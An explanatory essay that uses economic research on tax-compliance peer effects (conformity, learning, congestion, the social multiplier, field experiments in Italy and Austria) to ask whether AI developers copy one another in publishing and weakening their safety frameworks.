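# Tax-compliance peer effects and the spread of safety frameworks among AI developers

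## Tax compliance, AI safety frameworks and the question of imitation

A safety framework is a published document in which an AI developer states how it will assess its most capable models for severe risks, such as help with making biological weapons, and what safeguards it will apply. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve developers had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a research organisation that tests AI models and did much to popularise these frameworks. The twelve include Anthropic's closest rivals, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as the chipmaker NVIDIA, the Korean internet company Naver and the Emirati technology group G42.

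The spread of safety frameworks among AI developers looks like contagion, in which one firm adopts a practice and its rivals copy it, but it could also result from a common deadline. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies (later twenty) agreed to publish frameworks. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), they were to do so before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Companies working to that deadline could have produced similar documents around the same time without reading each other's.

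Economists who study tax have the same difficulty. Taxpayers in one town may be more honest than those in the next because they copy one another, or because their tax office is stricter. Over several decades, economists have built models and experiments to tell these two explanations apart, and much of that work also applies to AI developers.

### The taxpayer who looks at nobody else

Complying with a tax means filing a return on time, reporting the right amounts and paying what is due. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, notes that people fail at each of these on purpose or by accident.

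The standard economic model deals with reporting. Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo published it in 1972, building on Gary Becker's economics of crime, in which a would-be offender compares the gain from an offence with the chance and the size of the punishment. Their taxpayer earns an income W, which the tax office cannot see without an audit, and chooses an amount X to declare. Declared income bears tax at a rate t. With probability p the office audits the taxpayer, finds everything, and charges a penalty rate f, higher than t, on whatever the taxpayer left out. The taxpayer picks the X that gives the highest expected utility:

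EU = (1 − p) · U(W − tX) + p · U(W − tX − f(W − X))

Hiding one more dollar saves t in tax and costs f if there is an audit, which happens with probability p, so the expected gain is t − pf. A taxpayer will therefore hide something whenever pf is less than t. This holds even for a risk-averse taxpayer, because someone who has hidden nothing faces no risk yet. Each further dollar hidden widens the gap between the outcomes with and without an audit, so a risk-averse taxpayer stops at some point where someone indifferent to risk would continue.

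If, for illustration, the tax rate is 30%, the penalty rate is 60% and the chance of an audit is one in twenty, the first hidden dollar saves 30 cents in tax and costs 3 cents in penalties on average. Full honesty would pay only if the tax authority audited at least half of all taxpayers.

With numbers like these, the model seems to predict far more cheating than anyone observes. The US tax authority, the IRS (2024), estimates that Americans pay about 85% of the tax they owe voluntarily and on time. The model can explain some of this gap without conscience or social pressure, because employers and banks report many incomes directly to the tax office, which makes the chance of detection on those incomes much higher than the audit rate suggests. The IRS finds higher compliance where third parties report income, and higher still where they also withhold the tax. High compliance alone is therefore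 weak evidence that taxpayers influence one another.

The model leaves out other people, including neighbours, colleagues and competitors. In the model, a whole town can become more honest only if p, f, t or the townspeople's own incomes or tastes change.

### Peer effects and shared causes

Suppose the council collects rubbish on Wednesday mornings, and by Tuesday night nearly every house on a street has its bin at the kerb. Some households put theirs out because they saw the bin next door. This is a peer effect, a change in an actor's behaviour caused by the behaviour of others in its reference group. The reference group is the set of people or firms the actor responds to, in this case the houses visible from the front window. Other households put their bins out because they read the council's calendar. The calendar is a shared cause, an outside influence that leads several actors to do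 the same thing without copying each other.

Someone walking down the street on Tuesday night could not tell which households had put their bins out because their neighbours did and which were responding to a shared cause. Telling them apart would take a disruption to one household's routine. If the family at number 12 goes on holiday and the people at number 14 then forget their bin, number 14 was watching number 12. The distinction also matters in practice, because under a peer effect a reminder to one household also reaches its neighbours (economists call the amplification a social multiplier), while under a shared cause it affects only the household that receives it.

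*Tax Evasion and Social Interactions*, an experimental study, uses a classification by the economist Charles Manski to separate three reasons why members of a real group might report similar incomes. They may conform to what the others report. They may react to how the tax office treats the others, for instance to a neighbour's lower tax rate, which the study calls a fairness effect. Or they may have been alike from the start. When participants chose how much income to report, they knew their own tax rate and audit risk, those of their group, and the group's average report. The results fitted the fairness effect and rejected conformity. This is only one laboratory experiment, but the distinction is useful for AI because a developer might relax its safeguards in response to a rival relaxing its own, or in response to the rival operating under a laxer law. Only the first is a peer effect in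 the sense defined here.

Reference groups can also be narrower than an outsider would guess. UCLA Anderson Review's *Who Cares When Foreigners Adopt AI?* describes an experiment on 3,300 firms in twelve EU countries. The researchers told a random half of the firms how many similar firms, at home and abroad, had invested in AI. Those firms then planned to put 10.13% of their investment into AI, compared with 8.33% for the rest. Because the researchers assigned the information randomly, a shared cause cannot explain the gap. The increase came mostly from firms that had badly underestimated how many domestic competitors had invested in AI, and news about foreign competitors seemed to make no difference.

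These firms were buying AI, though, not restraining it. A firm has a reason to buy a profitable tool when it hears that a competitor has bought one, but learning that a competitor has accepted a costly safeguard could make it either more or less likely to accept one too.

### What a framework contains

*Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) divides the contents of safety frameworks into identifying and assessing risks, mitigating them, and governance, meaning who decides and who checks. Most frameworks connect these parts with conditional promises. The developer names a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would become seriously dangerous. It then runs evaluations to test whether a model has reached that level, and commits to particular safeguards if one has.

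OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, sets a threshold called High for biological and chemical weapons. In the wording that METR reproduces, a model reaches this threshold if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. "Counterfactual" means beyond what a person could have got from the tools available in 2021. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model that reaches this threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. A higher threshold, Critical, requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

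So OpenAI sets the threshold, runs the process that tests for it and judges, as the word "sufficiently" allows, whether the safeguards are good enough.

The twelve documents are similar but differ in many ways. By METR's count, all twelve describe safeguards for deployment, but only nine set capability thresholds and only eight give conditions for halting a model's development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds similar methods across developers, but different risk tiers, testing schedules and promises about what happens when a test goes badly. The similarities alone do not show that developers copied one another, since working from the same template would also produce similar documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later companion document, says the company's approach draws on one such template, a proposal introduced by METR, which is neither a rival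 developer nor a government.

Frameworks began as voluntary documents but now have some legal force. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are also expected to maintain one.

### Publishing a framework and keeping it

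The California law covers both adopting a safety framework, which means publishing one, and keeping it, which means doing what it says. Adopting a framework resembles filing a tax return, and keeping it resembles reporting honestly on that return.

Most of the US tax shortfall comes from people underreporting what they owe. The IRS projected that Americans would fail to pay $696 billion of their 2022 taxes on time. People who did not file on time accounted for $63 billion of that, or 9%. Understatement on returns filed on time accounted for $539 billion, or 77%, and the remaining $94 billion was tax that people reported but did not pay on time. The agency extrapolated these figures from audits of returns for 2014 to 2016, and they are still in use because newer estimates are late, as the Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* explains.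 Even if they are inexact, they show that anyone who judged compliance by counting returns would miss about nine-tenths of the shortfall.

Counting frameworks could mislead in the same way. Nobody has a comparable breakdown for AI developers, but their record of keeping earlier voluntary promises is uneven. A study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that they did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights, the files someone would need to steal a model.

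Unlike taxpayers, developers can also change the rules they follow. In its original policy, Anthropic pledged to stop training a model that passed a danger threshold unless the company could be confident of its safety. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic still publishes a framework, so a count of adopters does not reflect the change.

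This case is not unusual. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks and found 306 material changes to existing commitments. Of these, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Zhu coded the changes with the help of language models and without a second human coder, so the exact share is somewhat uncertain, but the overall direction was the same when other models recoded a sample. A developer can therefore comply fully with its current framework while promising less than it did a year earlier, so any claim that it has complied has to specify which version.

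Rivals can also see more easily whether a developer has adopted a framework than whether it follows it. Google DeepMind can read Anthropic's framework on the day it appears, but it cannot easily check whether Anthropic ran its tests properly, much as a taxpayer cannot look inside a neighbour's return. Developers can therefore imitate adoption they observe directly, but to imitate one another's compliance they have to rely largely on suspicion, rumour and whatever a company chooses to disclose. They nonetheless say that they pay attention to one another's conduct. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the AI governance research centre GovAI, six developers state in their frameworks that they weigh the risk of a model against the models their competitors already have.

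### Three explanations and the missing measurement

There are three competing explanations for the spread of safety frameworks among AI developers. The first is imitation, where developers publish, keep or weaken their frameworks because other developers do. The second is government pressure, where summits and laws push all developers at once and so make them appear to copy each other. The third is that each developer acts for its own reasons, such as its leaders' views about risk or its customers' demands, and would have done much the same without rivals.

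Both the imitation account and the government account have some initial support. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic credits its own policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to develop theirs. Anthropic is hardly a neutral judge of its own influence, though it was in a position to know some of what happened. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) supports the government account, because the company published it expressly to show how its practices fit the Californian law and the European code.

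*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the documents on several dimensions. On governance, it gave Anthropic 49%, OpenAI 35%, Microsoft 25% and Amazon 21%. This wide spread suggests that developers may be acting independently rather than copying one another. The same study offers another possible explanation, which is that companies with less capable models may face less outside pressure to be thorough. Different explanations can also be true of different companies, or of the same company at different times.

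Proof that taxpayers follow their neighbours would not show that OpenAI follows Anthropic, because taxpayers are millions of households under one tax code, while AI developers are a dozen rival companies that draft their own obligations. The tax research does offer models precise enough to be proved wrong, and tests that have already revealed cases where economists mistook resemblance for influence.

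Nobody appears to have published an estimate of a peer effect among AI developers as of December 2026. The closest thing is a laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), in which paired volunteers chose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also built up a risk of a setback for any player who won or tied. The game ran for at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

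The researchers had expected players to behave more safely under a higher maximum risk, and cautious people to choose Unsafe less often. The data supported neither prediction, but the opponent's previous move did predict an Unsafe choice. In the fullest regressions, which cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people, an opponent's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by roughly 1.8 to 1.9, with the other terms at their baseline values. The researchers devised this exploratory analysis after their planned tests had failed, and the players were volunteers with small stakes. The study still measured a response to a rival, and that response was in conduct, which is closer to keeping a framework than to publishing one.

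A theoretical model gives a tentative prediction for the opposite case, in which one developer holds back. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), laboratories compete for a commercial prize while their research adds to a risk of catastrophe that would ruin them all. When one laboratory cuts its research to the level that would be best for the group, its rivals slow down too, but only part of the way.

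## How one taxpayer's compliance comes to depend on others'

To enter Allingham and Sandmo's model, other people have to change some part of the taxpayer's calculation. Manski (2000), in *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions*, describes how one person's actions can affect another's decision by changing what the other person wants, expects to happen, or is able to do. Tax economists have used all three. Conformity and fairness change how much a taxpayer wants to be honest, learning changes beliefs about audits, and congestion changes the actual chance of an audit.

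### Conformity and reputation

*Tax Evasion and Social Interactions* adds a social payoff to the standard model. The taxpayer still pays tax on each dollar declared, but also gets some satisfaction from declaring it, worth s in money. The taxpayer hides a first dollar only if the expected gain, t − pf, is greater than s. In the earlier example, with a 30% tax, a 60% penalty rate and one audit for every twenty taxpayers, that gain was 27 cents. A social payoff of 10 cents would not stop the taxpayer from hiding some income, but a payoff of 30 cents would.

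If s is fixed, it reflects only the taxpayer's conscience, and the neighbours have no effect on it. *Individual morality and reputation costs as deterrents to tax evasion* (Gordon, 1989) and *A model of tax evasion with group conformity and social customs* (Myles and Naylor, 1996) made the payoff depend on other people, by assuming that people gain something from following the usual practice of their reference group. Suppose, for illustration, that s is 40 cents multiplied by the share of neighbours who are honest. When 80% are honest, s is 32 cents and the taxpayer declares everything. If the share falls to 60%, s drops to 24 cents and the taxpayer starts hiding income, although the tax rate, the penalty and the chance of an audit have not changed. Reputation can work in the same way, if an evader who is exposed loses less standing in a town where evasion is common.

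In Myles and Naylor's model, the group influences only whether a taxpayer evades. Someone who evades has already given up the reward for honesty, so the amount they hide depends only on the usual gamble on being audited. If more neighbours were honest, fewer people would evade, but those who still did would hide as much as before. In Gordon's model, the group can also affect the amount, so having more honest neighbours could lead even people who still evade to hide less.

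If people conform to those around them, influence should follow social ties, regardless of which tax office they deal with. Traxler models several communities, each with its own norm. If the authorities relax enforcement for one community, its members evade more, which weakens the norm in other communities influenced by it, even though the authorities treat those communities the same as before. In *Tax Evasion and Social Interactions*, the effect can also be negative, because some people may prefer to deviate from their group and would therefore declare less as the others declared more.

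### Fairness

The same social payoff can depend on how the tax office treats other people. In *Tax Evasion and Social Interactions*, it rises with the tax rate and audit risk that the rest of the group faces, if one's own stay the same. A shopkeeper taxed at 30% should therefore declare more if the other shopkeepers are taxed at 40% than if they are taxed at 20%.

A government could cause this by giving the other shopkeepers a tax cut, even if they did not change their behaviour. The effect also stops after one step, because a shopkeeper who declares less in protest does not change anyone else's tax rate. Under conformity, by contrast, the shopkeeper's lower declaration would give the others a reason to declare less, and their response would in turn influence the shopkeeper.

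However, a response to unfairness is easy to mistake for a peer effect. If some shopkeepers get a tax cut and change what they declare, and another declares less out of resentment at not getting it, an outsider will see several declarations change at around the same time and may conclude that someone was copying.

### Learning about the risk

Taxpayers rarely know the true chance of an audit, but they can learn about it from other people's experience. A plumber who faces the same 30% tax and 60% penalty rate might believe that the tax office audits 60% of returns. At those rates, evasion is worthwhile only if the chance of an audit is below one half, so the plumber declares everything. Then ten colleagues mention that they have been hiding income and that the office audited only one of them. If the plumber treats the original belief as six audits in ten earlier cases and gives the colleagues'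 experience equal weight, the new estimate is seven audits in twenty cases, or 35%, which is low enough to make evasion look worthwhile.

The plumber has no wish to fit in and no complaint about anyone's tax rate, so learning predicts different behavior from conformity. News about colleagues should matter only to someone who did not already know the audit risk. The tax office could therefore remove the effect by publishing its real audit rate, although this would reduce revenue if most people overestimate it. The direction of the effect also depends on what happened to the colleagues. If the office had audited nine of the ten, the plumber would have had more reason to stay honest, even though just as many colleagues were evading.

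According to *Tax Evasion and Social Interactions*, taxpayers can learn from their peers not only the odds of an audit but also cheaper ways to hide income, or ways to reduce the penalty after an audit.

### Congestion

When more people evade tax, the tax office is less able to pursue each of them, so evasion becomes more attractive to others. Congestion usually discourages people instead. As more drivers choose a road, for example, traffic slows and some of them stay at home.

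Suppose a local office can recognise suspicious returns but has time to investigate only 50 a year. If 100 people in the district evade, each has a one-in-two chance of being investigated. At the rates above, the expected penalty on a hidden dollar is then 30 cents, equal to the tax saved. If 200 people evade, the chance falls to one in four and the expected penalty to 15 cents. Each evader therefore lowers the risk for the others, which can affect their decisions even if they don't know or approve of one another and haven't heard that evasion is increasing, provided they have a roughly correct idea of their own risk.

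Papp and Takats build a model of this kind, in which the tax authority has a fixed amount of time for audits because adding capacity takes years. In their model, a small tax cut can make taxpayers much more likely to declare their incomes correctly, because the audit risk changes with their behaviour.

Congestion should affect everyone who shares the same auditors and nobody else. Two brothers-in-law in different tax districts might influence each other through conformity or learning, but not through congestion. The effect should also disappear if the government hires enough auditors to keep up with the caseload.

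### The linear model and the social multiplier

Conformity, learning and congestion can all make one person's compliance rise with other people's. The simplest way to write this down is a straight line. Let y be the percentage of income that a person declares:

y = a + x + b × (average compliance of the others)

Here a is the same for everyone, x covers the person's own circumstances and tastes, and b is how many points the person's compliance rises when the others' average rises by one point. If b is zero, the person's compliance doesn't depend on the others'.

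Now take the average over the whole group. Call average compliance Y and the average of the personal terms X. Everyone appears equally often among "the others", so the average of the last term is simply bY:

Y = a + X + bY

Moving bY to the left gives (1 − b)Y = a + X, and therefore:

Y = (a + X) / (1 − b)

If something raises everyone's x by one unit, average compliance rises by 1/(1 − b), the social multiplier. The multiplier is 1 when b = 0, 2 when b = 0.5, and 3 when b = 2/3.

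Suppose a is 20, X is 20 and b is 0.5, so that average compliance is 80%. The tax office sends everyone a reminder that would by itself raise each person's compliance by 5 points. Each person then sees the others' average rise by 5 points and adds another 2.5, which leads to a further 1.25, and so on. The increases add up to 10 points, so average compliance settles at 90%. If the office had instead sent the reminder to only one person in a group of twelve, the individual increases across the group would have added up to 10 points, with nearly half coming from the other eleven people.

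As b rises, the multiplier grows slowly at first and then very fast. Glaeser, Sacerdote and Scheinkman point out in *The Social Multiplier* (2002) that large multipliers usually require b to be at least about a third, which gives a multiplier of 1.5. At b = 0.9 the multiplier is 10. At b = 1 the formula breaks down, and economists turn to curved responses, which can have two stable outcomes. If people prefer to differ from their group, b is negative and the multiplier is less than 1.

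Fairness is a response to how other people are treated, so it does not belong in b. Glaeser and colleagues show that when people respond only to one another's given characteristics, the multiplier is at most 1 + b. A coefficient of 2/3 then gives at most 1.67 instead of 3, because characteristics, unlike behaviour, do not change in response to other people and so create no feedback.

Glaeser and colleagues measure the multiplier by dividing how strongly an influence predicts behaviour among whole groups by how strongly it predicts behaviour among individuals. In large groups this ratio equals 1/(1 − b), but in small groups it is lower, because each individual's result already includes some feedback from the others. With b = 0.5, the ratio is 1.92 in a group of twelve and 1.5 in a pair.

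### The Italian audits

Galbiati and Zanella (2012), in *The tax evasion social multiplier*, estimated the multiplier from audits of about 80,000 small businesses and professionals in Italy. These taxpayers have many opportunities to evade because no employer reports their earnings to the tax office. Di Gregorio and Paradisi (2022), drawing partly on that study, say that the undeclared share of such income in Italy may well exceed 40%.

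In their congestion model, taxpayers affect one another by taking up the local tax authority's time. Each taxpayer's reference group is therefore the people who share the same auditors. In a study of conformity, by contrast, the researcher has to guess whether a dentist responds to other dentists, friends or neighbors.

Galbiati and Zanella estimated the multiplier from how much concealed income varied. If taxpayers acted independently, high and low evaders would largely cancel out within each district, and district averages would be close together. For example, with 100 taxpayers per district and a standard deviation of €10,000 between individuals, the averages would have a standard deviation of €1,000. A multiplier of 3 would triple the chance differences between districts, raising the standard deviation of the averages to €3,000. Their variance, which is the square of the standard deviation,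 would be nine times as large.

Districts' averages can also differ for ordinary reasons, such as a stricter office or more restaurants. *The Social Multiplier of Tax Evasion* (Galbiati and Zanella, 2008), an earlier version of the study, therefore uses a method published by Bryan Graham that compares the variances in different subpopulations. Suppose chance alone would give the averages a variance of 1 in one set of districts and 2 in another, but the actual variances are 14 and 23. One extra unit of chance variance has produced nine extra units of actual variance, so the multiplier is the square root of nine, or 3. The remaining 5 units in each set come from ordinary differences between districts.

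The method works only if those ordinary differences are equally large in both sets. The authors acknowledge that they had to impose restrictions of this kind, but argue that the restrictions follow naturally from their model. They also feared that a sample full of suspicious cases could have distorted the variances, since tax offices do not normally pick returns at random. To their surprise, the roughly 75,000 taxpayers in the earlier version did not differ statistically from a random sample.

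The estimated multiplier is about 3, which in the linear model means that b is about 2/3. If tougher enforcement would reduce average concealed income by €1,000 when taxpayers don't influence one another, it would reduce it by about €3,000 when they do. The effect of looser enforcement would be magnified to the same extent.

In Galbiati and Zanella's model, nobody's attitude to tax changes. A dentist who despises tax evaders and never discusses money will still hide more income when the local auditors are overwhelmed, because the dentist's own risk of being caught has fallen. A multiplier of 3 could therefore arise even if Italians don't pick up a relaxed attitude to tax from one another.

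Excess variance does not rule out imitation either, because it shows how strongly people in a district affect one another but not how. If dentists in the same town also copied one another, the variance would rise in the same way. The attribution to congestion comes from the model. A change in the number of auditors could separate the two explanations. Galbiati and Zanella describe their multiplier as a short-run effect, lasting only while the authorities fail to adjust their auditing resources to the amount of evasion. If the government sent more auditors wherever evasion rose, a multiplier due to congestion would shrink towards 1, whereas one due to imitation would remain.

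### Why group data do not settle the matter

Manski separates responses to peers' behaviour from responses to their characteristics and from the effects of shared circumstances, such as having the same local tax office or similar jobs. Conformity, learning and congestion are responses to behaviour. *Tax Evasion and Social Interactions* classes fairness as a response to characteristics, because other taxpayers' tax rates and audit risks are given facts about them.

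Manski gives the example of a school that provides extra tutoring to some of its pupils. If pupils respond to one another's achievement, the tutored pupils' improvement helps the untutored ones, whose improvement in turn helps the tutored pupils again. If pupils respond only to their classmates' family backgrounds, or do similarly well only because they have the same teachers, the tutoring helps only those who receive it. A school deciding how much to spend on tutors would want to know which of these is true, but it usually can't find out from records of pupils' results.

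The linear model shows why. Let x now stand for something that a researcher can observe, such as how much of a person's income an employer reports, in units that each add one point to that person's own compliance. Add a term cX for any response to what the other people are like, where X is again the group average of x. Add another term, dX, for shared circumstances that happen to go with it, such as stricter tax offices in towns with many employees. In a large group the average of the others is practically the same as the group average, so:

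y = a + x + bY + cX + dX

Averaging over the group and solving for Y, as before, gives:

Y = [a + (1 + c + d)X] / (1 − b)

Putting this back into the equation for y removes Y altogether:

y = a/(1 − b) + x + [(b + c + d)/(1 − b)] × X

A researcher can measure the coefficient on X, the expression in square brackets, by comparing individuals in different groups. But many combinations of b, c and d produce the same coefficient. It is exactly 1 in each row of the following table.

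| What links the group's members | b | c | d | Coefficient on X | Average rise from a reminder worth one point to each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to peers' behaviour | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Response to peers' characteristics | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared circumstances | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Some of each | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.25 |

All four groups would look the same in the data, but a reminder from the tax office would have twice the effect in one of them as in two of the others. Someone who assumed that d is zero could conclude that people respond to one another in some way, but could not separate b from c.

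This is called the reflection problem, a name Manski (2006) explains in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* by comparing it to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same moment. An observer who knew nothing about optics could not tell whether the person moved the image, the image moved the person, or something else moved both. Watching for longer would not help, just as collecting more data of the same kind does not solve the reflection problem.

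The derivation also assumed that the researcher knew who belonged to which group. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, shows that researchers cannot learn this from data on behaviour. Suppose a researcher guesses that plumbers in Turin follow one another, and tests the guess by checking whether their compliance moves with the average for Turin's plumbers. It will do so one for one, even if every plumber decides alone, because the average is calculated from the same plumbers' compliance.

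These mistakes can be large. Glaeser and colleagues estimated multipliers for crime of 1.7 across American counties, 2.8 across states and 8.2 for the whole nation. The last figure would mean a b of almost 0.9, and they say they do not necessarily believe in interactions that strong. People with similar unobserved traits often live in the same places, which can look like a multiplier. *Tax Evasion and Social Interactions* cites research on teenage smoking in which the estimated peer effect fell by half after the researcher corrected for such problems.

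Random assignment avoids much of this trouble, because people who did not choose their group have no particular reason to resemble its members. Dartmouth College assigned roommates randomly, and Glaeser and colleagues found only weak peer effects on academic achievement there but strong ones on whether students joined social groups. The multipliers for joining were 1.4 on floors of eight students and 2.2 in dormitories of 28. Without randomisation, researchers need another source of information. Galbiati and Zanella used variances, and Cohen-Cole (2004) shows that the problem can be solved if people respond to several reference groups at once. Manski recommends well-designed experiments and asking people directly how they see their dealings with one another.

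### The same mechanisms among AI developers

A developer would be conforming if it published a safety framework because customers and staff would think badly of the only leading company without one. It would be responding to what it saw as unfair treatment if it relaxed its safeguards because a rival in another country was regulated less strictly. A developer that saw a rival break a safety pledge without losing customers or paying a fine could learn that breaking its own would be less risky than it had thought. Congestion would arise if so many developers fell short of their frameworks at once that the few regulators and outside testers able to check them had less time for each.

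## What tax experiments found about peers

Some of the best evidence on how compliance spreads comes from television licences in Austria. In 2005, every household with a television or radio had to register and pay about €230 a year for public broadcasting, although those who didn't pay could still receive the programmes. The collection agency compared its list of payers with the official register of residents, wrote to households that seemed to be missing from the list, and sent an inspector if they did not reply. Evaders risked a fine of up to €2,180.

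A licence fee is simpler than an income tax because a household only has to register, with no amount to declare. The Austrian evidence is therefore more relevant to whether people file than to whether they report honestly. It is especially useful because the agency had records on every household in the country, including those it had never written to or visited.

### Letters to suspected evaders

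In a trial in autumn 2005, the agency randomly divided more than 50,000 suspected evaders into groups. Some received nothing, and some received a plain letter asking why they had not registered a television or radio. Others received a threatening letter, which added that the agency was likely to catch evaders and described the legal and financial consequences.

Drago, Mengel and Traxler (2019), in *Compliance Behavior in Networks*, studied suspected evaders who were not part of the trial but lived near people who were. Some of these evaders had recently moved in, and others had ignored so many letters that the agency had stopped writing to them.

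The researchers studied only municipalities with fewer than 2,000 households, because their survey showed that people in larger towns often live in blocks of flats and seldom talk to their neighbours. They linked any two homes within 50 metres of each other and counted each set of linked homes as one network. This produced 3,764 networks with about 68,000 households, including 14,987 suspected evaders outside the trial. The typical network had six households.

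Some networks had more trial households than others, perhaps because evasion was more common there. The researchers therefore compared networks with the same share of households in the trial, so that only chance determined how many of them received each letter. For example, two streets might each have six homes, three of them in the trial. The agency writes to two of the trial households on one street and all three on the other. If, across many such pairs, evaders outside the trial register more often on the streets that received the third letter, that letter is the likely cause.

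In a network of six, one extra threatening letter raised the chance that an evader outside the trial would register within 50 days by 7 percentage points, and a plain letter raised it by 5 points. Such a network contained about one of these evaders on average, so 1,000 extra threatening letters would lead 68 households outside the trial to register, and 1,000 plain letters would lead 48. Among the households that received the letters, 1,000 threatening letters produced about 66 registrations and 1,000 plain ones about 59. The total effect was therefore about 2.0 times the direct effect for threatening letters and 1.8 times for plain ones, and Drago and colleagues put the social multiplier at roughly two.

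That figure is approximate. About 36% of the people who received letters were already paying, often because a misspelt name had confused the agency's records. They could not respond by registering, which lowers the direct effect and makes the spillover look larger by comparison. The result comes from villages and small towns, and the researchers say it is hard to know whether it would hold in cities.

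### Copying compliance or passing on news

In the linear model, a multiplier of two would mean that b is 0.5, but only if the Austrian households were responding to their neighbours' compliance. They could not see that compliance because both the letters and the registrations were private, so they could influence one another only by talking.

Drago and colleagues surveyed almost 2,000 Austrians about conversations with neighbours. Licence fees rarely came up, but almost two-thirds of respondents said they would warn their neighbour if they received a letter hinting at an inspection.

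The pattern of registrations also suggests that people were passing on warnings. Among recipients, the threatening letter produced about 12% more registrations than the plain one. Its spillover to neighbours was 45% larger, though it should have been only about 12% larger if neighbours had simply copied the people who registered. The researchers also looked at networks where everyone who received a letter had already been paying. Some of their neighbours still registered, even though they had no change in behaviour to copy.

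Imitation may have played some part. The spillover, especially from plain letters, was smaller where more of the recipients had already been paying, so a neighbour's switch to paying seems to have increased it. A household that had always paid might also have mentioned this for the first time when the letter arrived. Drago and colleagues conclude that information clearly contributed and that people also responded somewhat to others' behaviour, but they cannot say how much each mattered.

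The two explanations differ on what else would spread. If people copy each other's compliance, a household that starts paying for any reason, such as a bad conscience, will influence the people around it. If they pass on news of enforcement, a household that quietly starts paying will influence nobody, while one that receives a frightening letter may influence the whole street even if it had always paid. In the second case, the multiplier describes the effect of letters and should not be applied to other causes of compliance.

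### How far the news travelled

The effect of plain letters was mostly limited to homes within 50 metres of a recipient. Threatening letters also affected those homes' neighbours and some households further away. When Drago and colleagues treated each municipality as a single group, they could no longer detect any spillover, even though the average municipality had fewer than 1,800 inhabitants.

The researchers checked that the result was not just due to smaller groups providing more variation. Within each municipality, they shuffled the households into random groups of ten, ignoring where people lived, and repeated the analysis 1,000 times. Only one shuffle produced an estimate larger than the real one. A researcher who assumed that people respond to their whole town would have wrongly concluded that they did not respond to anyone.

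Letters to households with many close neighbours had larger spillovers, and for plain letters the effect might double. The spillover was about half as large where recipients of the same letter lived next to one another more often than expected by chance. This last result is less certain because it was statistically significant when the researchers divided networks into clustered and unclustered ones, but not when they used a finer scale of clustering.

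A likely reason is that news of letters to adjoining houses reaches many of the same people. Telling someone a second time seems to have had less effect than telling someone new. This is some evidence against high thresholds, at least for warnings. If most evaders had needed to hear from several neighbours before they registered, clustering the letters should have increased the spillover.

### Inspectors in the snow

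The same agency's inspectors provide a second test. The agency had 207 inspectors in the winter of 2005–06, most of them part-time. They wore no uniform, drove their own cars and did not announce their visits. They chose when and where to work. The agency paid them €20 for each household they registered but did not reimburse their travel.

In *Enforcement Spillovers*, Rincke and Traxler (2009) studied whether catching some evaders led others in the same municipality to register voluntarily. Comparing municipalities directly would be misleading because inspectors may prefer places where many people evade. Such places would have many detections and few voluntary registrations, which would hide any spillover.

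The researchers got around this problem by using the weather. Snow was exceptionally heavy that winter, so inspectors avoided mountain villages and worked more in places that were easier to reach. Snow therefore changed the number of evaders they caught for reasons unrelated to how honest a place was. It could also have affected registrations directly, for instance by keeping people from picking up a form at the post office. But the researchers found no sign of this in municipalities that inspectors never visited.

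Across 1,275 municipalities over five months, each detection led to about 0.36 extra voluntary registrations, with a wide margin of error from about 0.14 to 0.58. In a municipality of 1,000 households, about 60 would be evading. If inspectors caught 20 of them, about seven of the other 40 would then register without a visit. A simple comparison that doesn't use the weather gives an estimate of only 0.13 extra registrations per detection.

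Few of these people could have seen an inspector at a neighbour's door. Rincke and Traxler repeated the analysis for small municipalities, excluding any where someone had registered voluntarily very close to a household that an inspector had caught that month. The estimate was still 0.36. News of inspections therefore seems to have travelled further than news of plain letters, and the threatening letters also had a wider reach than the plain ones. People may talk more about alarming news.

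The effect appeared within a single month, so Rincke and Traxler think people registered more out of fear of formal or social penalties than out of conformity. However, they could not separate these explanations with their data.

### Firms and families

Tax news can also spread through professional advisers. In *Heard It Through the Grapevine*, Boning and colleagues (2020) studied US firms at risk of not handing over the taxes they withhold from employees' pay. They chose at random which firms would receive a letter, a visit from a tax officer or neither. Visited firms paid substantially more, and other clients of their tax preparers paid slightly more. Letters had a much smaller effect on the firms that received them and did not affect other firms.

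By contrast, the visits led the visited firms' subsidiaries to pay slightly less tax. An average across all the linked firms would have hidden this difference.

Peer effects can also spread ways of paying less tax. In *Social Networks and Tax Avoidance*, Alstadsæter, Kopczuk and Telle (2019) studied Norwegian shareholders before a dividend tax increase. Shareholders could legally avoid the increase by moving their shares into a holding company, and they were more likely to do so if family members had done it.

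### Conformity in the laboratory

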